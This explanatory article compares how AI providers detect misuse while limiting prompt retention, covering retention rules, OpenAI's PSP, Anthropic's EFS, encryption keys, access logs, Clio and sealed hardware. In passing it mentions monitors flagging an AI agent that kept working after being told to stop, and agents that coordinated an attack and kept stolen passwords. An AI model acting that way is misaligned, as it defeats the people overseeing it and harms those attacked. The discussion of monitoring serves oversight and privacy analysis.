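Mestre could only stop using Claude, but large businesses had enough bargaining power to change how AI companies store their prompts. After many of them objected to Anthropic's new retention rule in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced systems that look for misuse across many requests without letting company staff read the text.

### From the June rule to the November beta

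On June 9, 2026, Anthropic excluded its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from zero data retention (ZDR). Anyone who used them had to let their prompts and outputs be stored for 30 days, even through Amazon's or Google's cloud, where the cloud company holds the data. Businesses could keep ZDR for older models and turn on retention in one workspace, a separate part of their account, to use Fable 5 there. Requests to Fable 5 from workspaces without retention failed with an error message, which Anthropic's *API and data retention* reproduces.

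Many businesses, particularly in regulated industries, found the rule hard to accept. Anthropic later acknowledged that a company that lets another firm hold its data has to notify its customers and change its contracts. Some companies also work under strict rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug safety reports, so they wanted their own trained staff to review any alerts.

On August 19, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing (PSP). It criticised "recent frontier-model deployments" that required customers to let the provider retain sensitive content, but did not name Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing PSP with early customers and planned a wider release and a white paper for September.

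Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1. It had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including large American banks, and offered some of them ZDR on Fable until EFS was ready. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that EFS became available as a public beta in late November.

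### What applies in December 2026

The September announcement left the 30-day rule in place, although some coverage suggested it had been abolished. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, wrote that the company was "backing away" from it. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, at least 30 days of retention is still the default for every version of Fable and Mythos, including the 5.2 models. The temporary exception covers only Fable and applies to eligible customers' internal business applications, with separate terms for some products built on Claude. Anthropic can withdraw the exception.

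OpenAI's developer documentation now lists PSP as an option for customers with ZDR and refers to a technical white paper. But OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. It then applies one of two substitutes, Private Retention or Safety Retention. The main arrangements for businesses are therefore these:

| Arrangement | Where the provider or customer stores prompts | Can the provider's staff read them? |
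|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for Fable and Mythos | With Anthropic or the cloud company, for at least 30 days | A few approved reviewers can, for example after a flag |
| Anthropic's temporary ZDR for Fable | Nowhere, unless Anthropic's systems flag them | Possibly, if flagged |
| Anthropic's EFS (beta) | In the customer's own cloud storage | No, if the customer has chosen fully automated review |
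| OpenAI's ZDR with PSP | In storage the customer controls | No, except for images flagged as possible child abuse material |
| OpenAI's Private Retention with PSP | On OpenAI's servers, encrypted | Only if the law requires it, with the same exception for images |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | On OpenAI's servers, if a classifier flags them | Yes |

Anthropic may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years whatever the customer's arrangement, including ordinary ZDR. Businesses also have to check which parts of EFS they have switched on, because customer storage, customer-held encryption keys and fully automated review are separate choices.

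### How Private Safety Processing handles a request

Suppose the tenant hires a law firm that uses an OpenAI model under ZDR with PSP. A lawyer pastes in a letter from the tenant's cardiologist and asks the model to draft a letter to the landlord. The text has to reach OpenAI's servers in readable form, and OpenAI's usual classifiers check the request in isolation. The stored copy stays in infrastructure that the firm controls.

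OpenAI's software then checks the firm's related requests together for patterns such as repeated attempts to get round a refusal, or an AI agent that kept working after someone told it to stop. If it finds one, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert, while the firm receives the full alert. OpenAI can suspend the account on that basis, but its staff can't open the text. The firm can investigate with its own records and choose what to show OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

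In August, OpenAI was also developing a version for customers who don't want to run their own storage. OpenAI would store the encrypted text, and the customer would control the keys. OpenAI's staff would have no copy of the keys. The software would still have to decrypt the text to analyse it, so the protection depends on how strictly the system keeps the people who maintain the software from seeing what it decrypts.

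PSP leaves OpenAI with a difficult decision when an alert is serious. If OpenAI knows only that the alert is "cyber, high severity", it can't tell whether a security team is testing its own network or an attacker is probing someone else's. If the customer doesn't respond, OpenAI has to either suspend a possibly innocent business or let a possible attack continue.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards differs

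EFS also stores the text in the customer's cloud account, but it gives the customer more of the responsibility. Anthropic's software analyses a "rolling window" of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the window's length, so outsiders can't tell how slow a campaign the software could detect.

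When the software detects a pattern, it creates a Safety Case, a record of the alert that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team retrieves the case and investigates. As an example of what single-request checks can miss, Pogorelec cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions.

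Which company runs the monitoring depends on how the customer buys Claude. Anthropic runs it on its own platform. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs it, and the data never leaves that company's environment. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after transferring the text to the customer's storage, so the provider's exposure should be limited to the time before the transfer and the moments when the monitoring software reads the text.

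EFS sends its alerts to the customer, so it works best when the customer is the victim and badly when the customer is responsible for the misuse. A bank whose API key has been stolen has every reason to read the alert and cancel the key. But the platform Anthropic investigated in spring 2026, which hid life scientists' questions behind a ZDR service, would have been very unlikely to report itself. Anthropic can reduce this risk by vetting its customers, and it still checks individual requests. PSP handles the problem somewhat better because OpenAI learns at least the category and severity.

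Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company. Suppose a business sends a million requests a day, each with 20 kilobytes of text, and keeps them for 30 days. That is 600 gigabytes. At Amazon's longstanding US list prices, a month would cost roughly

600 × $0.023 = $14 for storage

30,000,000 × $0.000005 = $150 for writing each request as a separate file

600 × $0.09 = $54 if all the text leaves Amazon's network for analysis

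or about $220 in total. Agents' requests can be far longer than 20 kilobytes, but even a bill ten times as high would be small for a company of this size. The larger cost is people. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue.

The announcements of PSP and EFS don't indicate how many of those alerts will be false. Published figures mostly concern checks on single exchanges. In 2025, Anthropic reported that classifiers had cut the success rate of attempts to bypass Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. The classifiers refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests and increased computing costs by about 24%. A system that judges weeks of activity could have a higher or lower false-alarm rate, which customers will need to know to decide how many investigators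 to hire.

### What a court could still obtain

If the police served a warrant on Anthropic for a law firm's EFS conversations, Anthropic would normally have no stored text to hand over. It could provide account details and perhaps some classifier results, which it keeps even for ZDR customers. OpenAI could disclose the alerts it had received. A wiretap order could still cover future requests, as it could under ZDR.

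The text would still exist in the firm's own storage, though. A grand jury can subpoena a company's documents without showing probable cause, so the government might get the text from the customer more easily than it could have from Anthropic. The customer would at least know about the demand and could object. A law firm could claim attorney-client privilege, which an AI company could hardly do on its behalf. If investigators went to the cloud company instead, they might receive only encrypted files.

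Moving from true ZDR to EFS can increase a business's exposure in lawsuits, because it creates a log of the business's prompts when there may have been none anywhere before. An opponent can ask a judge to order the business to preserve that log and hand over the relevant parts.

A more aggressive litigant might try to get the text through Anthropic. US civil procedure lets litigants request documents in a party's "possession, custody, or control", and federal courts in New York have found control where a party had the practical ability to obtain a document. The New York Times could argue that a company has that ability if its software reads its customers' storage. Anthropic would reply that its contracts and technical controls allow the software to read that storage only to look for misuse. Anthropic's argument seems stronger, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

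OpenAI's Private Retention offers less protection against such orders because the text is on OpenAI's servers. The company excludes the text from human review "unless required by applicable law", which suggests it expects to be able to produce readable text when a court demands it.

### When only the provider's software reads the text

The main objection to both systems is that the provider's own software still reads everything. The companies reply that their staff can't read the conversations. This is a substantial improvement, because it stops a contractor from gossiping about a user's divorce or a bribed employee from looking up a dissident's conversations. The software also adds little to what the provider already learns, since the model must process every prompt anyway.

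The reply is weaker if someone deliberately changes what the software looks for. Suppose an alert has one of ten categories and four levels of severity. It can then take 40 forms, so it carries at most

log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits

of information, about as much as a single letter of the alphabet. Nobody can smuggle out a medical letter that way. But one bit is enough to answer a well-chosen question, such as whether a law firm's staff have discussed a particular client. A government could try to make the provider add that question to the list, and the customer might never notice.

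US constitutional law may not give much weight to whether a person or a machine handles the information, either. In *Smith v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court compared the phone company's switching equipment to a human operator and declined to treat automation as a reason for a different result. A court could still decide that users have a stronger expectation of privacy when a system is built to keep staff out.

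Customers can verify part of what the companies promise. If the text is in their own storage, their audit logs can record when the provider's software reads it, and they can revoke the software's access. But they can't see what the software does with the text. White papers help experts judge the design, but they can't prove which program is running on a particular day. Proving that requires a technical check or regular inspection by an independent auditor.

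### Google's move of location data to phones

Google has shown that a redesign can end a category of police demand. In December 2023, it announced that it would move Location History, the data at issue in *Chatrie*, from its servers to users' phones. It also cut the default retention period for new data from 18 months to three. Users could still back up the data to Google's servers, but it would be encrypted so that Google couldn't read it.

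Geofence warrants work only if one company can search millions of people's locations at once. Google could no longer do that with Location History after the move. The police can still search the phone of someone they already suspect, but the detectives in Midlothian had no suspect and would have needed another lead. Google didn't need a court ruling or a new law to make this change.

Users gave up some convenience and protection against data loss. They could no longer view their location timeline in a web browser, and in March 2025 a technical fault deleted some people's data. Those with an encrypted backup could recover it, but many without one lost years of records.

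AI companies can copy only half of this design. A phone can work out its own location, but the most capable models run in data centres, so the prompt has to leave the phone. The provider can still move the stored copy, as EFS and PSP do for businesses. Both also preserve the ability to search the data automatically, which Google gave up, so the pressure to use that ability for other purposes may return.

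### Keeping less text

A simpler approach is to delete most prompts after a few days and keep only what a classifier flags. If a provider deletes ordinary prompts after seven days and keeps the 1% that it flags for two years, the amount it stores is equivalent to

0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × 730 ≈ 14 days of traffic

which is less than half of what a 30-day log contains. The flaw is that the classifier has to recognise the important requests before anyone knows what they were part of. In the earlier example of a campaign that sent 80 mildly suspicious requests over 20 days, suppose the classifier flagged 5% of them. An investigator who received an alarm on the last day would have the 28 requests from the final week and about three of the 52 earlier ones. That might be enough to ban the account but not to warn the people it had targeted at the beginning.

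Keeping scores without text reduces storage much further, but it leaves investigators with no prompts to check an alarm against. Providers could instead store more detailed data such as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Software can compare embeddings to find near-identical prompts. But embeddings are much less anonymous than they look. Morris and colleagues (2023) reconstructed 92% of short passages word for word from their embeddings in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. A company that replaces prompts with embeddings should therefore protect them as carefully as prompts.

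### Keys and access logs

A customer can also leave the text with the provider but control the encryption key. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* explains that customers can create a key in Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's key service and disable it at any time. Anthropic can no longer decrypt the data within about an hour of the key being disabled. This is useful if a customer ends the relationship or learns of a break-in, but if someone deletes the key by mistake, Anthropic can't recover the data.

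Anthropic's systems can use the customer's key while it is active, so the key does little to stop a warrant that arrives during that time. A customer who disables the key after learning of an investigation could be accused of destroying evidence. If Anthropic preserves a conversation for an investigation, it re-encrypts it with a key the customer doesn't control, and the customer can't lock it afterwards.

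Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a service of the same name that notifies customers when an employee views their text. Each time, the company's internal tools create an entry with the time, the employee's department and a reason. The entry does not name the employee, and it may take two business days to arrive.

Anthropic also commits these entries to an append-only, signed log, which is in beta. Logs of this kind typically use a hash tree. The software computes a short digital fingerprint of each entry, then combines the fingerprints in pairs until one remains for the entire log. Changing any entry changes the final fingerprint, so a customer who has saved an earlier one can detect the change. To check one entry among 1,024, the customer needs only ten other fingerprints, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

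This can prove that no one has altered or removed an entry, but not that every view was recorded, because an employee who bypassed the monitored tools would leave no entry. The service also doesn't report reading by automated systems, and it doesn't cover consumers, Claude's business chat products or customers of Amazon Bedrock.

It is also unclear whether the log records government demands. Anthropic publishes four reasons for an entry: a safety review, a response to an incident, an investigation of a policy violation and a child safety report. None of them covers a warrant, so customers have no guarantee that the log would show if Anthropic gave conversations to the police. A gag order could also prevent such an entry.

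### Patterns without individual conversations

Anthropic's Clio uses Claude to summarise conversations, group similar summaries and describe each group. Analysts see a description such as "help with tenancy disputes" instead of the tenant's own words. Clio removes identifying details, leaves out groups that are too small and runs a further automated check for private information. Under Anthropic's rules for this kind of analysis, employees have no access to the raw conversations.

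Tamkin and colleagues (2024) introduced the system in *Clio* and tested it on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. They estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations would cost about $50, far less than paying people to read them.

Clio has also helped to find misuse. In 2024, it revealed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. To ban those accounts, however, Anthropic had to trace the pattern to the people behind it. A strictly anonymous version of Clio could show that a type of fraud was growing but not who was committing it.

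A minimum group size protects the privacy of people with unusual conversations, such as a patient with a rare illness, but it can also hide misuse by a few accounts. If a group must include at least 100 accounts to appear, an espionage campaign run from ten accounts will not show up unless the system puts it in a larger group of ordinary programmers. Clio also needs conversations to analyse, so it reduces how many staff read but not necessarily how many the company stores.

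### Sealed hardware

In 2024 Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute, a system of servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Before sending a request, the phone checks that particular servers are running software whose fingerprint appears in a public log, and encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. The servers delete the request after answering it, and Apple has removed the tools administrators normally use to log in and inspect a server. A relay run by another company hides the user's IP address.

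Outside researchers can inspect the published software, and Apple offers up to $1 million for finding the most serious flaws. This makes Apple's privacy claims much easier to verify than a promise in a policy. The system also leaves police and hackers with almost nothing to collect afterwards.

But a server that keeps no record of requests can't detect that the same person has sent 300 versions of one. Apple designed its system to make it difficult to single out one user's requests, which hinders misuse investigators as much as corrupt employees. Apple accepts that trade-off for features that summarise emails or rewrite text, but it would be much riskier for a model that can break into computer networks.

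A provider could keep recent requests encrypted so that only sealed hardware can open them, and publish a fingerprint of the software that searches them for misuse. Customers could then check that the approved program was running and that it released only alerts. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* for combining encryption, sealed hardware and this kind of remote check with safety monitoring. The talk lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are especially difficult because a provider must change its classifiers quickly when criminals find a way round them, and outsiders must approve each new version. Publishing the classifier would help outsiders verify it, but would also help criminals evade it.

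Sealed hardware can also leak. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors. An attacker needs physical access to the server, so the danger is smaller than that of a database without a password. But data centre workers have the easiest access, and the design is supposed to keep them out too.

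### Why consumers are still waiting

The new systems are for businesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that PSP doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had ZDR. Anthropic's June rule didn't affect consumers because the company was already storing their conversations. If the tenant asks Claude or ChatGPT about the lease from a personal account, the ordinary retention periods and review rules still apply.

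Extending EFS to consumers would be harder than providing more storage. A bank's security team can investigate an employee who triggers an alert, but a private account has no security team, so the alert would go to the suspect. The provider could instead receive the alert's category and severity, as OpenAI does under PSP, but it would have to ban people or report them to the police without reading what they wrote. OpenAI's reviewers could not have assessed the Tumbler Ridge account under those conditions.

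Consumers could still get some of the benefits. A provider could encrypt saved chats with a key on the user's phone and keep a separate, readable copy for a short time to check for misuse. The user would keep years of history, but the company, the police or a hacker could read only the last week or month of it on the provider's servers. Some smaller services already encrypt chat histories this way, including Proton's chatbot Lumo, which stores saved conversations in a form that Proton says it can't read.

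The table compares these designs. "Later investigation" means being able to read old requests after an alarm. The warrant column refers to demands served on the AI provider.

| Design | Detection across requests | Later investigation | Exposure to warrants | Exposure to breaches | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 30-day log | Good for up to a month | Good for up to a month | High | High | Little |
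| ZDR with single-request checks | Poor | Poor, except for flagged text | Low | Low | Little |
| Seven-day log plus flagged items | Good for a week, then patchy | Patchy after a week | Medium | Medium | Little |
| Scores without text | Fair | Poor | Low for text, but scores remain | Low to medium | Little |
| Customer-managed key | Good while the key works | Good while the key works | High while the key works | Lower if the intruder can't use the key | Customer can audit key use |
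| Access log added to stored text | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Little change, though staff are easier to catch | Good for recorded views |
| Clio | Good for large patterns, poor for rare ones | Depends on access to the original text | Depends on the underlying log | Depends on the underlying log | Published method and tests |
| PSP with customer storage | Potentially good | By the customer, or by OpenAI if the customer shares text | Low for past text | Moves mainly to the customer | Customer can audit storage, not the software |
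| EFS with all its options | Potentially good | By the customer | Low for past text | Moves mainly to the customer | Customer can audit storage, not the software |
| Private Cloud Compute | Very poor | Very poor | Very low | Very low | Strong |
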